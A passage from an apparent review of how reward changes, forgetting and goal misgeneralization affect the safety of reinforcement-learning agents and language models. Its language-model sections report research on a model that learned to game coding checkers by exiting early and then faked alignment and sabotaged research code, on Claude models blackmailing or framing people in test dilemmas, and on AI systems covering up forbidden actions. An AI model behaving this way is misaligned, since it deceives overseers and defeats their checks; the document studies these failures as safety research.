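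| Final episode | 0.684 | 0.608 | 0.620 |

The second row shows each agent before it has learned anything from the new reward, when it is in the same position as a frozen policy. Almost nothing changes, as the argument above predicts. The measure is coarse, since a single episode in one of the five runs moves the average by 0.004 and the largest possible drop is 0.02. But it can still show a shift that disrupts behaviour at once, as it did when DQN fell by the full 0.02 after the experimenters moved the starting position instead of changing the reward.

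Success rates fell as the agents learned from the changed reward. DQN's fell gradually to less than half its earlier level and then partly recovered. A2C's dropped early and stayed low, while PPO's declined moderately and did not recover. These falls understate the effect of the change, because the agents would have kept improving without it. The averages over all 400 episodes imply that DQN's success rate in the last 150 was about 25 percentage points lower than in runs where the reward did not change.

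It is less clear why success fell at all, because the reward for reaching the target was still positive. One possible reason is that this reward no longer outweighed the step penalties on a long trip. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1 per step, any trip of more than ten steps has a negative return, and many trips on a grid of this size are longer than that. Another possible reason is that the agents had to relearn all their value estimates from rewards on a different scale. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

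The result also provides little evidence about safety. The success rate does not count collisions, so it cannot show whether the agents hit more obstacles once the penalty for each collision was cut to a tenth. In this grid, an agent that runs into an obstacle stays where it is, so a collision never provides a shortcut as the walkway does. A test of the warehouse problem would need a hazard on the quickest route and a count of how often the agent enters it.

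Which algorithm copes best depends on the measure. Wibowo and colleagues use a single score that combines performance before and after the change, final performance and recovery time. DQN scores highest at 0.657, followed by A2C at 0.605 and PPO at 0.544, but DQN also started from the highest level of performance. The order reverses when the algorithms are ranked by how little their average success fell, with PPO losing 5.5 points, A2C 18.7 and DQN 21.1. Neither ranking is certain, because the results varied widely between runs.

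The evidence against DQN is much clearer in an earlier experiment by Steinparz and colleagues. Agents gained 1 point for each green item they collected and lost 1 point for each red item, and the experimenters repeatedly swapped the two values over two million steps. PPO recovered, most easily when the swaps were gradual and the intervals between them were long. DQN failed under every schedule. It had almost stopped exploring by the time of the swap, and its memory was full of steps with the old rewards. It recovered from an abrupt swap when the experimenters gave it a smaller memory and restarted its exploration at the moment of the change, but a deployed agent would not have information about when the change happened.

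The two results are compatible. In the grid, the target stayed good and the obstacles stayed bad, so DQN's old memories were still roughly right. After red and green are swapped, the same memories favour the opposite of what is now rewarded. If an operator reverses a goal, for example by telling vehicles to clear an area that they used to deliver to, a learner with a long memory may keep doing the old task long after it starts to be penalised.

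### Forgetting old hazards

Further training can also make an agent unsafe even when the new reward does not favour unsafe behaviour. A neural network uses the same parameters for many situations, so adjusting them for a new task can overwrite what it learned about an old one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, tested whether agents forget hazards. In Frozen Lake, a small grid, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained an agent with PPO on one arrangement of holes, continued its training on a second arrangement, and then put it back on the first. They repeated this ten times with each of three methods:

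- Unconstrained training simply continues PPO on the new lake.
- Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing parameters, which is larger for those that mattered most to the old task.
- SafeAdapt, their own method, sets limits that no parameter may cross.

All three methods produced agents that always reached the goal on the new lake. Back on the old one, the picture was very different.

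| Method | Safe choices in states next to a hazard | Episodes without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent with unconstrained training still chose safely in 88% of the dangerous states but fell in 90% of episodes, because one wrong choice on its usual path is enough to make it fall. The reported spread between runs fits a pattern in which each agent either always fell or never did, with one agent in ten staying safe after unconstrained training and six in ten after elastic weight consolidation. The agents' input included which lake they were on, so a lack of that information does not explain the falls.

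In a second environment, where agents collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, no method led to an unsafe episode on the old task. Agents trained with the two methods without hard limits would still have chosen unsafe actions in 7% of the dangerous states on average, but they happened not to pass through those states. A different starting position could have led them there.

SafeAdapt's guarantee comes from a certificate that engineers compute before the new training begins. They start with a rule that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to a harmful state in the next step. For example, moving towards a hole from the cell beside it is unsafe. They then list every state with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions. The agent always takes its most probable action, so it is safe if, in every listed state, that action is one of the safe actions listed for that state.

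The most probable action must be safe if the k safe actions have a total probability above k/(k + 1). If an unsafe action with probability q were the most probable, each safe action would have a probability of at most q, so their total would be at most kq. Since q is at most 1 minus that total, the total could not exceed k/(k + 1). With three safe actions out of four, the threshold is 0.75.

To find out how far the parameters can move before any state falls below its threshold, the method next puts a range around each parameter and passes these ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, suppose a state has one safe and one unsafe action, whose scores are two parameters with values 2 and 1. If each may move by 0.3, the safe score is at least 1.7 and the unsafe one at most 1.3. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities then gives the safe action a probability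 of at least 0.60, above the threshold of 0.5. If each could move by 0.5, the two scores could meet and the certificate would fail. An optimiser looks for the largest set of ranges that passes in every dangerous state. During the new training, the method moves any parameter that leaves its range back to the edge of that range.

The ranges are therefore a constraint on the parameters, whereas elastic weight consolidation is only a penalty.

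The two lakes had holes in different places, so the experiment demonstrates forgetting but does not isolate the effect of a reward change. The proof uses only states, actions and the labels of unsafe actions, so it does not depend on the reward. If an operator changes only the reward and leaves the hazards in place, the certificate for the old task also covers the new one. In the experiment, by contrast, the certificate guaranteed nothing about the holes in the second lake.

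The certificate applies only if the states are few enough to check one by one, every dangerous state has a safe action, and the original policy already passes the test. Even then, there may be no good policy for the new task within the ranges. On a larger lake of 8 by 8 cells, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task but did slightly worse on the new one.

### Language models trained on a new reward

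Developers of language models routinely change the reward. They first train a model to refuse harmful requests, among other things, and may later train it to solve mathematics problems or write working code. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Under such a reward, a model gets no reward for either refusing a request for bomb-making instructions or complying with it.

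Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, analysed when this kind of training leaves refusals intact. The training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. For each prompt, the best solution multiplies the original probability of every type of answer by

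e^(g/β)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here g is the probability that this type of answer earns the reward. If safety and success are statistically independent across the types of answer, the share of safe answers stays exactly the same.

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. If neither answer can earn the reward, these probabilities don't change. But if a badly written checker gives every compliant answer a reward of 1, and the weight on the KL penalty, β, is 0.5, the probability of compliance is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4 before normalisation. The refusal rate then drops to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.74) ≈ 55%. With β = 0.25, it drops to 14%. The KL term doesn't prevent this because it is only a penalty, which the reward can outweigh.

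Cho and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the change in safety when independence fails. The limit is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between the two models' probabilities. In the example with β = 0.5, it is about 1.17, which rules out nothing because the share of safe answers can't change by more than 1.

A more basic weakness of the theory is that it treats each prompt separately, as if a model could learn better answers to mathematics problems without changing its other answers. In a real network, all the answers depend on shared parameters, so the model could forget its refusals, as the agents on the frozen lake forgot the old holes, even if the reward does not encourage this. Only experiments can show how much this matters.

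Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics or coding made versions of the open model Qwen2.5 better at reasoning and maintained or improved their safety guardrails. They tested models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 1,418 prompts that asked for harmful content or raised sensitive topics, including hate speech and threats to physical safety. Two automatic judges rated the answers. The result held for both model sizes and two training algorithms. This is encouraging, but three of the six models had started from versions of Qwen2.5 without instruction tuning, which probably had less safety behaviour to lose.

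Other work suggests the opposite. Cho and colleagues cite Kassianik and Karbasi (2025) and Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that guardrails erode when models optimise for a task's reward, and Qi and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training examples are harmless. The disagreement may be partly due to differences in the reward. A checker that rewards only correct sums is close to the independent case, while a reward for pleasing users or completing any request is not.

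A checker can also pass programs that have not solved the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its production models. One trick was to end the program early in a way that the checker recorded as a pass. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims and trying to sabotage research code.

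In that study, the safety training came after the coding reward, which is the reverse of the order in the usual worry about erosion. It restored good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This casts some doubt on the reassuring results for Qwen2.5, which rest on direct, chat-like requests. A model could respond safely to all 1,418 of them and still be unsafe when it uses software tools.

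MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies for the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, safety training on more varied situations, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat but did not go on to misbehave in other ways. The checker rewarded the same tricks whether or not the model was told this, so the reward alone did not determine what the model learned from training.

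## Whether safe behaviour carries over to goals not seen in training

Engineers do not always retrain an agent when its goal changes. A goal-conditioned policy, for example, can act immediately on a goal that never came up in training. It must then be able to carry out the new task and to do so safely. A vehicle trained on deliveries to nine loading bays might find its way to a tenth but drive across a walkway that none of the earlier routes came near. SafeAdapt's certificate would not help, because it protects only safe behaviour that the agent already had on an old task.

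In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which control agents and language models could do tasks not seen in training but often did not do them safely. They ask whether better training would fix this or whether safety is inherently harder to transfer.

### From the task to the best controller

Their argument concerns an agent that learns by imitation, copying a teacher on some tasks and then facing others. The teacher is either safe or unsafe, where "unsafe" means only that it ignores safety. The argument has four steps:

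- Even an agent that copies its teacher perfectly on the training tasks has to guess what the teacher would do on a new one.
- The guess is harder if the teacher's behaviour changes sharply between similar tasks.
- In a simple family of control problems, the safe teacher's behaviour can change much more sharply than the unsafe teacher's.
- Safe behaviour can therefore carry over less well than the ability to do the task, however well the agent learned the training tasks.

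In these control problems, the state x is a list of numbers, such as how far a machine is from where it should be. The next state is Ax + Bu + Dw, where u is the action, w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. The reward at each step is

−xᵀQx − uᵀRu

The matrix Q sets the penalty for each deviation, and R sets the penalty for acting. R stays fixed, so Q alone defines the task, and a new task is a reward change in the strict sense. For every Q, the best policy multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q), called the controller. The unsafe teacher maximises the expected return under random disturbances that average out to zero. The safe teacher maximises the return under the worst disturbances whose total squared size stays within a limit, a requirement called H∞-robustness in control theory.

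The Lipschitz constant of K measures how sharply the controller can change with the task. It is the largest value, over all pairs of tasks, of

‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

where ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix. If the constant is 2 and a new task lies 0.1 away from the nearest training task, the right controller may differ by up to 0.2 from the one the agent knows.

With a single number as the state, the two teachers can be compared by hand. Let x be the warehouse vehicle's sideways distance from the centre line of an aisle. The next distance is 0.25x + u + w, so three quarters of any deviation disappears at each step even without steering. The reward is −qx² − u², and the vehicle steers back by k times its deviation. If the squared disturbances add up to at most 1, the worst case is a long, gentle push to one side, which costs up to

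(q + k²) / (0.75 + k)²

This is lowest at k = q/0.75. Once k reaches 0.25, steering cancels the whole deviation in one step. Steering harder would overshoot the line and raise the worst-case cost, so the safe teacher keeps k at 0.25.

| Cost of deviation, q | Unsafe teacher's k | Safe teacher's k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.133 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.250 |

The unsafe teacher steers a little more as the penalty for deviating rises. Random pushes partly cancel and the vehicle drifts back by itself, so a small penalty hardly justifies steering. The effect of a steady push builds up, so the safe teacher goes from no steering to full correction within the first fifth of the penalty range. The Lipschitz constants are 1.33 for the safe teacher and 0.27 for the unsafe one, a ratio of 5.

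### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 1 of Slutzky and colleagues gives a lower limit on this ratio for states with any number of dimensions:

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The alignment factor α lies between 0 and 1, and is 1 if deviations fade most slowly in the direction in which actions have the strongest effect and are penalised least.

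The proof shows that the unsafe teacher's constant is at most 2‖A‖‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖(1 + 2‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖), which shrinks to zero along with ‖A‖. For the safe teacher, it splits the problem into one-dimensional problems like the vehicle's. This gives a lower bound of α³‖B‖‖R⁻¹‖, which does not contain ‖A‖. Dividing the safe teacher's bound by the unsafe teacher's gives the theorem. The ratio can therefore be arbitrarily large in systems where deviations fade quickly by themselves.

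The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- ‖A‖ must be below a limit that simplifies to 1 / (1 + √2(1 + ‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)). This is never more than about 0.41, so every deviation must lose more than half its size at each step without any action.
- A, B and D must be symmetric and must commute with one another and with R, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference. This is what allows the proof to split the problem into separate dimensions.
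- In at least one of the directions that determine α, neither A nor D may be zero.

Even when all three hold, the factor in front of Lip(K_unsafe) can be less than 1, in which case the theorem does not establish which teacher's behaviour changes more sharply. For the vehicle, the factor is 1/(0.25 × 6) ≈ 0.67, although the true ratio is 5. If deviations shrank to a tenth of their size at each step instead of a quarter, the factor would be 1.67 and the true ratio 11. Poor alignment weakens the result quickly, since an α of 0.5 divides the factor by 8.

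Slutzky and colleagues also estimated the ratio in random four-dimensional systems and found it was consistently above 1, including in systems that broke the assumptions or had a factor below 1.

The link between the Lipschitz constant and generalization is less rigorous than the theorem. The constant measures only a function's steepest change, and a function with one steep stretch may be easy to learn elsewhere. For the vehicle, the safe teacher's steering is the same for all q above 0.19, so a learner could predict it perfectly across four fifths of the range. Slutzky and colleagues describe the constant as a surrogate and rely on earlier work to connect it with generalization, so the experiments have to show whether the difference matters in practice.

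### Three experiments on unseen tasks

In each experiment, a learner copied a safe or an unsafe teacher and then faced tasks not in its training set. The measure was imitation error, the difference between the learner's output and the teacher's. Its scale varies between settings, so figures are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
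|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control, learning whole controllers | Safe | Not reported in the main comparison | 1,265.5 |
| | Unsafe | Not reported in the main comparison | 14.2 |
| Linear control, learning from sampled actions | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018.1 |
| | Unsafe | 1.4 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| | Safe, withstands pushes | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.3 | 24.8 |
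| Customer-records agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The linear control experiment used ten-dimensional systems and 80,000 random task matrices, four fifths of them for training. A neural network received the task matrix Q and output the whole controller. The error is the squared difference from the correct controller, divided by that controller's squared size and multiplied by 10,000. An error of 1,266 for the safe teacher means the network was typically wrong by about 36% of the controller's size, compared with 4% for the unsafe teacher. Because the measure divides by size, the gap can't come from safe controllers being larger. Each task matrix has 55 independent entries, so even 64,000 training tasks cover the possibilities thinly, which reduces accuracy most when the function being learned changes sharply.

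These systems had ‖A‖ = 0.5, which is outside the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment shows that the gap also occurs beyond the theorem's scope but does not test the theorem directly. In the second version, the network saw only sampled states and actions from 800 training tasks, and its error with the safe teacher rose to about 63% of the size of the correct action.

The second experiment trained a network to fly a simulated quadcopter to a target position. One safe teacher had learned to avoid 25 forbidden cubes, and the other had learned to cope with the worst possible push of up to 20% of the aircraft's weight. The network's error on unseen targets was at least five times as large with either safe teacher as with the unsafe one. The theorem covers only disturbances, but forbidden zones can make the safe route change even more sharply between neighbouring targets. If two such targets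 lie behind a cube, the safe route may pass the cube on the left for one and on the right for the other, while the direct routes are almost the same.

For the third experiment, Slutzky and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2, a language model with about one billion parameters, to operate customer-records software through a text-based browser. A typical task was to create an account with a given name and email address. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without instructions to meet safety requirements such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about invalid email addresses. On types of task not seen in training, the learner's error rose by about 9 points with the safe teacher and by 1 point with the unsafe one. This gap is much smaller than in the control experiments. The model is also tiny by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

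All three experiments used imitation. Safe behaviour might carry over to new goals better or worse in an agent that learns from its own successes and failures, or in one that plans with a model of its surroundings.

Imitation error also does not measure harm. Slutzky and colleagues chose it because safety requirements can change how much reward is attainable, so comparing returns would be misleading. But a learner that passes a cube on the left when its teacher would pass on the right has a large error and hits nothing, while one that copies the unsafe teacher perfectly has no error and may fly through the cube. The results show that the safe teacher's actions were harder to predict on new tasks. Finding out whether the learners also did more damage would require counting how often they entered the cubes.

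### Transferring knowledge of hazards

The cubes stayed in the same places for every target, so new hazards did not cause the quadcopter's difficulty. The learner had to infer from its teacher's detours where the cubes were and how to avoid them on the way to a new target. An alternative is to learn about the hazards separately, in a form that does not depend on the goal.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to estimate how many steps an agent is from danger. After each episode, the method labels every visited state with the number of actions the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state. If the episode was safe, the label is the longest distance the network considers. The network learns from these labels to predict a probability for each distance, and the method adds those probabilities to the agent's state. A vehicle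 near the walkway might receive a high probability for "one or two steps" whichever bay it is heading for. The training data come from the agent's past and present policies, so the estimate depends less on any particular route.

To motivate the method, Mani and colleagues used four versions of the island environment described in the background section. An agent that was given its distance from the water learned to reach the goal. Without this information, the agent came to rate nearly every state as dangerous and moved back and forth near its starting point, staying safe but not reaching the goal.

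They then tested transfer between two simulated navigation tasks. The estimator first learned from a task in which an agent had to press buttons in the right order while avoiding hazards. They then froze the estimator and gave its output to a new agent that had to reach a goal position. They report that the safety information transferred well and gave the new agent a useful starting point. This test is less demanding than Slutzky and colleagues' because the new agent still trained on the new task. The estimate can also partly reflect the old goal, because pressing the wrong button counted as unsafe in the first task, and which button is wrong depends on the task.

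A learner can also infer constraints from demonstrations. Slutzky and colleagues cite work by Kim, Swamy and others (2023) on learning safety constraints that several tasks share. Demonstrations of several tasks should help because one task can leave a constraint ambiguous. In the warehouse, if experts deliver only to bay 1 and never enter aisle 3, a learner can't tell whether aisle 3 is forbidden or merely out of the way. Deliveries to bay 3 that pass through the aisle show that it is allowed. If experts also go around the packing area on the way to several bays, even where crossing it would be faster, a shared constraint is the most likely explanation. A learner can apply that constraint to a new bay without having seen anyone drive there. But it can't tell from demonstrations whether a place is forbidden if no training task gave the experts a reason to enter it.

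The risk-adjusted rule of Chehade and colleagues, described with successor features, lets an agent adapt to a new goal or danger zone while in use. Chehade and colleagues train the stored policies without regard to risk, because cautious training may give them all similar routes and leave the agent no alternative when a different hazard appears. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, the rule lowered risk while preserving reward, without retraining.

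They also prove a guarantee. Measured by value minus c times risk, the agent falls short of the best risk-ignoring policy for the new task by at most

min C_j + 4Lc

C_j measures how much the new reward differs from the one that stored policy j was trained on. It counts only differences along the paths of that policy and the optimal policy, so the two rewards may differ completely elsewhere. L is another Lipschitz constant and limits how fast the risk can change as a policy changes where it spends its time. The guarantee weakens as operators give more weight to risk. It also requires exact estimates and a risk that does not change too abruptly. Operators can discard stored policies whose own risk is too high, but switching between the remaining ones can still be risky.

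Training one policy on many tasks does not by itself make it safe. In *CDCP*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested existing methods on nine simulated driving tasks, using only recorded data for training. A leading multi-task method earned high rewards, but its safety costs far exceeded acceptable levels. When they extended safe single-task methods to all nine tasks, some stayed within the cost limit but earned much less, and others exceeded it. Their own method generates sequences of actions from a description of the task, example trajectories and a desired cost. It earned more than the earlier methods while staying safe, and an operator can change the cost limit without retraining it.

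### Alignment training in new situations

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because they cannot train a model on every situation in which it might do harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with fictional dilemmas in which a model acting as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The researchers attribute such failures largely to gaps in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of conversations without software tools.

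Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 dilemmas much like those in the test, with responses that always avoided the misconduct, but this lowered the rate of misconduct only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values, and removed the instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The first set of responses had also avoided the misconduct, so the further improvement came from the reasons the model gave in the new ones.

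In the most efficient dataset, the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice had the same effect as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The advice also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on the near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the experimenters skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how it should behave), the rate was 19%.

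Kutasov and colleagues also found that safe behaviour carried over from training material that looked nothing like the test. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations also helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools. Most of these experiments used older, smaller Claude models, and the researchers caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

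The documents a model reads before its safety training can change what carries over from that training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical alignment training on demonstrations could adopt different values if they had first read different descriptions of how they should behave.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report successful transfer for narrower problems. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and excessive agreement with users. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In each case, however, the developers already knew which failure to look for and how to measure it.

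Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gives a broader and less favourable assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

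This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, because Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out, while they compared many datasets and singled out those that transferred best. In Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, thousands of good examples barely changed the model's behaviour on similar dilemmas, which is also a case of poor generalization.

### Why the findings differ

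The studies differ in what they transfer, in whether the agent can adapt to the new task, and in what they compare.

| Study | What carries over | Adaptation to the new task | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slutzky and colleagues | A copy of a teacher's actions | None | Safe teacher and unsafe teacher |
| Mani and colleagues | An estimate of the distance to danger | A new policy trains on the task | Agents with and without the estimate |
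| Chehade and colleagues | Stored policies and a record of where they go | The agent scores the policies again | Different ways of choosing or training policies |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Values and the reasons for them | None | Different training data |

The last column shows that the studies made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Slutzky and colleagues found that safe behaviour transfers less well than the ability to do a task. The other three studies found that some methods transfer safety better than others. A method may make an agent much safer on new tasks even if its safety still transfers less well than its ability to do them.

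Whether safe behaviour carries over to a new goal probably depends mostly on what the agent has learned. The location of a walkway is the same for every delivery, but the safe action at a junction depends on both the walkway and the destination. An agent that knows where the walkway is can work out the safe action for a new destination by planning or further training, while one that has only copied actions has to infer from examples how the walkway and destination together determine it. The advice data of Kutasov and colleagues may work for a similar reason, because a principle such as not using private information as a threat applies in many situations that call for different actions. Slutzky and colleagues suggest learning representations that simplify the relation between a task and its safe execution.

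This explanation does not fully cover their linear control problem, where the safe teacher protects the worst-case return. A new Q changes the return and therefore what the teacher has to protect, so a fixed map of hazards would not be enough. The quadcopter would test the explanation better. Experimenters could give the learner an estimate of its distance from the nearest cube, train it with the same safe teacher, and count how often it enters a cube on the way to unseen targets.

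## Objectives that training cannot tell apart

The agents in the experiments on unseen tasks received their new goal as an input or an instruction. An agent can also pursue the wrong goal because its training did not distinguish that goal from the one its designers meant. Suppose engineers want a warehouse vehicle to deliver to whichever loading bay is open, which is marked by a green sign. During training, only the north bay was open. After deployment, the staff open the south bay instead and move the sign there. The vehicle still drives smoothly around every worker and shelf, but it goes to the closed north bay.

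### Three explanations for one wrong turn

At least three different failures could produce this behaviour:

- Misspecified reward: the engineers wrote a rule that pays 50 points for reaching the north bay. The rule states the wrong thing, and a vehicle that maximises it goes north whichever bay is open.
- Ambiguous objective: the engineers wrote no rule but supplied recordings of a thousand good deliveries, all to the north bay and all under the green sign. "Go to the sign" and "go north" both fit every recording.
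- Goal misgeneralization: the rule pays 50 points for reaching the open bay, which is exactly what the engineers want. The vehicle earned the full reward in training by driving north, and driving north is what it learned.

The vehicle takes the same route each time, so watching it does not reveal which failure occurred. The reward at the closed north bay distinguishes two of the failures, because the misspecified rule still gives 50 points there and the correct rule gives none. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction. An agent that behaves badly still scores well on its training reward if that reward was misspecified, but scores badly on it if the agent has misgeneralized.

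Ambiguity is a property of the information the engineers supply, and it does not always lead to failure. A vehicle trained on the recordings might happen to learn to follow the sign. Even a reward rule that covers every case can leave the objective ambiguous, because the agent learns only from the rewards it has received, and it never received one for a trip to an open south bay.

In goal misgeneralization, the reward function stays the same, even though the behaviour looks like the result of a reward change. The vehicle now behaves like an optimal policy for "north bay", but R still gives the same number for the same state, action and next state as it did in training. The starting states have changed and now include a sign over the south bay. Rewriting the reward code cannot help because it is already correct. The vehicle needed training trips on which the two goals required different routes.

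### Why data leave the reward open

When engineers have recordings instead of a rule for the reward, they have to infer the reward. Inferring it from recordings of an expert is called inverse reinforcement learning. These recordings cannot identify a unique reward function, because potential-based shaping and other harmless changes alter the reward without altering what the expert would do. Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions remain possible for each kind of data, even when the data is unlimited.

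Recordings of an optimal expert show the right action only in the states the expert visits. In other states, the reward can be almost anything, as long as it does not make leaving the expert's route worthwhile.

Rewards are also commonly learned from a person who compares two trips and picks the better one. Even without errors, these comparisons give only a ranking, not how much better one trip is than another. Suppose a fast delivery is truly worth 10, a slow one 6 and a collision 0. A learned reward that assigns them 10, 1 and 0 agrees with every comparison. Now suppose a shortcut has an even chance of ending in a fast delivery or a collision, so it is worth 5 on average under both rewards. An agent that maximises the learned reward would take the shortcut, even though the slow route is better under the true reward.

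A person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. A standard model assumes that people err more often when two trips are close in value. In its simplest version, picking the better trip 73% of the time implies a difference of 1 point, and picking it 88% of the time implies 2 points. This inference works only if people err in exactly the assumed way and compare each pair many times.

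Combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if they rule out different objectives. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources from the same environment rule out similar ones.

### A learned reward on a wetter floor

A reward that fits one environment perfectly can be worthless in another. One action with two possible outcomes is enough to illustrate Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem, discussed earlier with harmless reward changes.

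Suppose braking at the end of an aisle on the training floor is equally likely to stop the vehicle in time or let it slide onto the walkway. The true reward is 10 for stopping and −10 for sliding, so braking averages 0. A learned reward with the two numbers swapped also averages 0, and an expert would drive the same way under both. If the floor then gets wetter and the vehicle slides nine times out of ten, braking averages −8 under the true reward and +8 under the learned one. An agent that maximises the learned reward then has a reason to make the vehicle slide.

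The learned reward could have produced any other average just as easily. Let x be the reward for stopping and y the reward for sliding. To fit the training floor and average L on the wet floor, they have to satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 0

0.1x + 0.9y = L

The solution is y = 1.25L and x = −1.25L, so sliding would have to earn 125 for an average of 100. Two such equations always have a solution if the probabilities on the two floors differ, so the theorem covers every state and action whose dynamics have changed. For those states and actions, a reward learned under the old dynamics is essentially unconstrained under the new ones.

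The argument holds only if the reward depends on where the action leads. If it depends only on the state and the action, braking has a single reward and there is nothing to swap. The data must also reflect only an action's average reward, as demonstrations do. A person who compares individual trips can report that stopping is better than sliding. But if no vehicle slid in training, comparisons of real trips do not determine the reward for sliding either.

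Watching the expert on both floors would help. If we could infer the true averages from the expert's driving, 0 on the training floor and −8 on the wet one, we could solve the equations to get x = 10 and y = −10. Earlier work showed that, for rewards that depend only on the state and the action, demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

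Collecting demonstrations takes effort, so it matters which dynamics engineers collect them under. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) first request demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, until the estimated reward is fairly reliable. They then request more wherever the expert's behaviour would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Their bound on the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than its competitors to learn an equally transferable reward.

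The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is optimal apart from a known degree of randomness. As with successor features, no number of demonstrations can teach the agent about a hazard that the features leave out.

An agent that trains directly on a reward has a similar problem, because its behaviour in training may be optimal for several goals that conflict only in situations it has not met. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a formal version of this. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation, but the best behaviour for one is very bad for the other in some new situation. Then at least one highly capable agent performs perfectly in training and pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. The proof assumes that training may produce any capable agent that is optimal on the training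 situations, so it shows that training could produce an agent with the wrong goal but does not estimate how likely that is.

### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated goal misgeneralization in trained agents. In experiments from 2021 and 2022, they used PPO to train agents on simple video games with randomly generated levels. The reward rule in every game was correct and stayed the same.

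In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, which is the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, still dodging the enemies and obstacles. It missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin still had some effect on its behaviour.

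Placing the coin randomly in some training levels largely solved the problem. When 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent was far more likely to go for the coin in the test, and raising that share helped further. The levels already had different layouts, so the agent had learned to cope with new ones, but none of these layouts rewarded it for choosing the coin over the right-hand end.

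In a maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. The experimenters then trained agents with the cheese at random positions in a region around the corner. Agents did better with larger regions, but they kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

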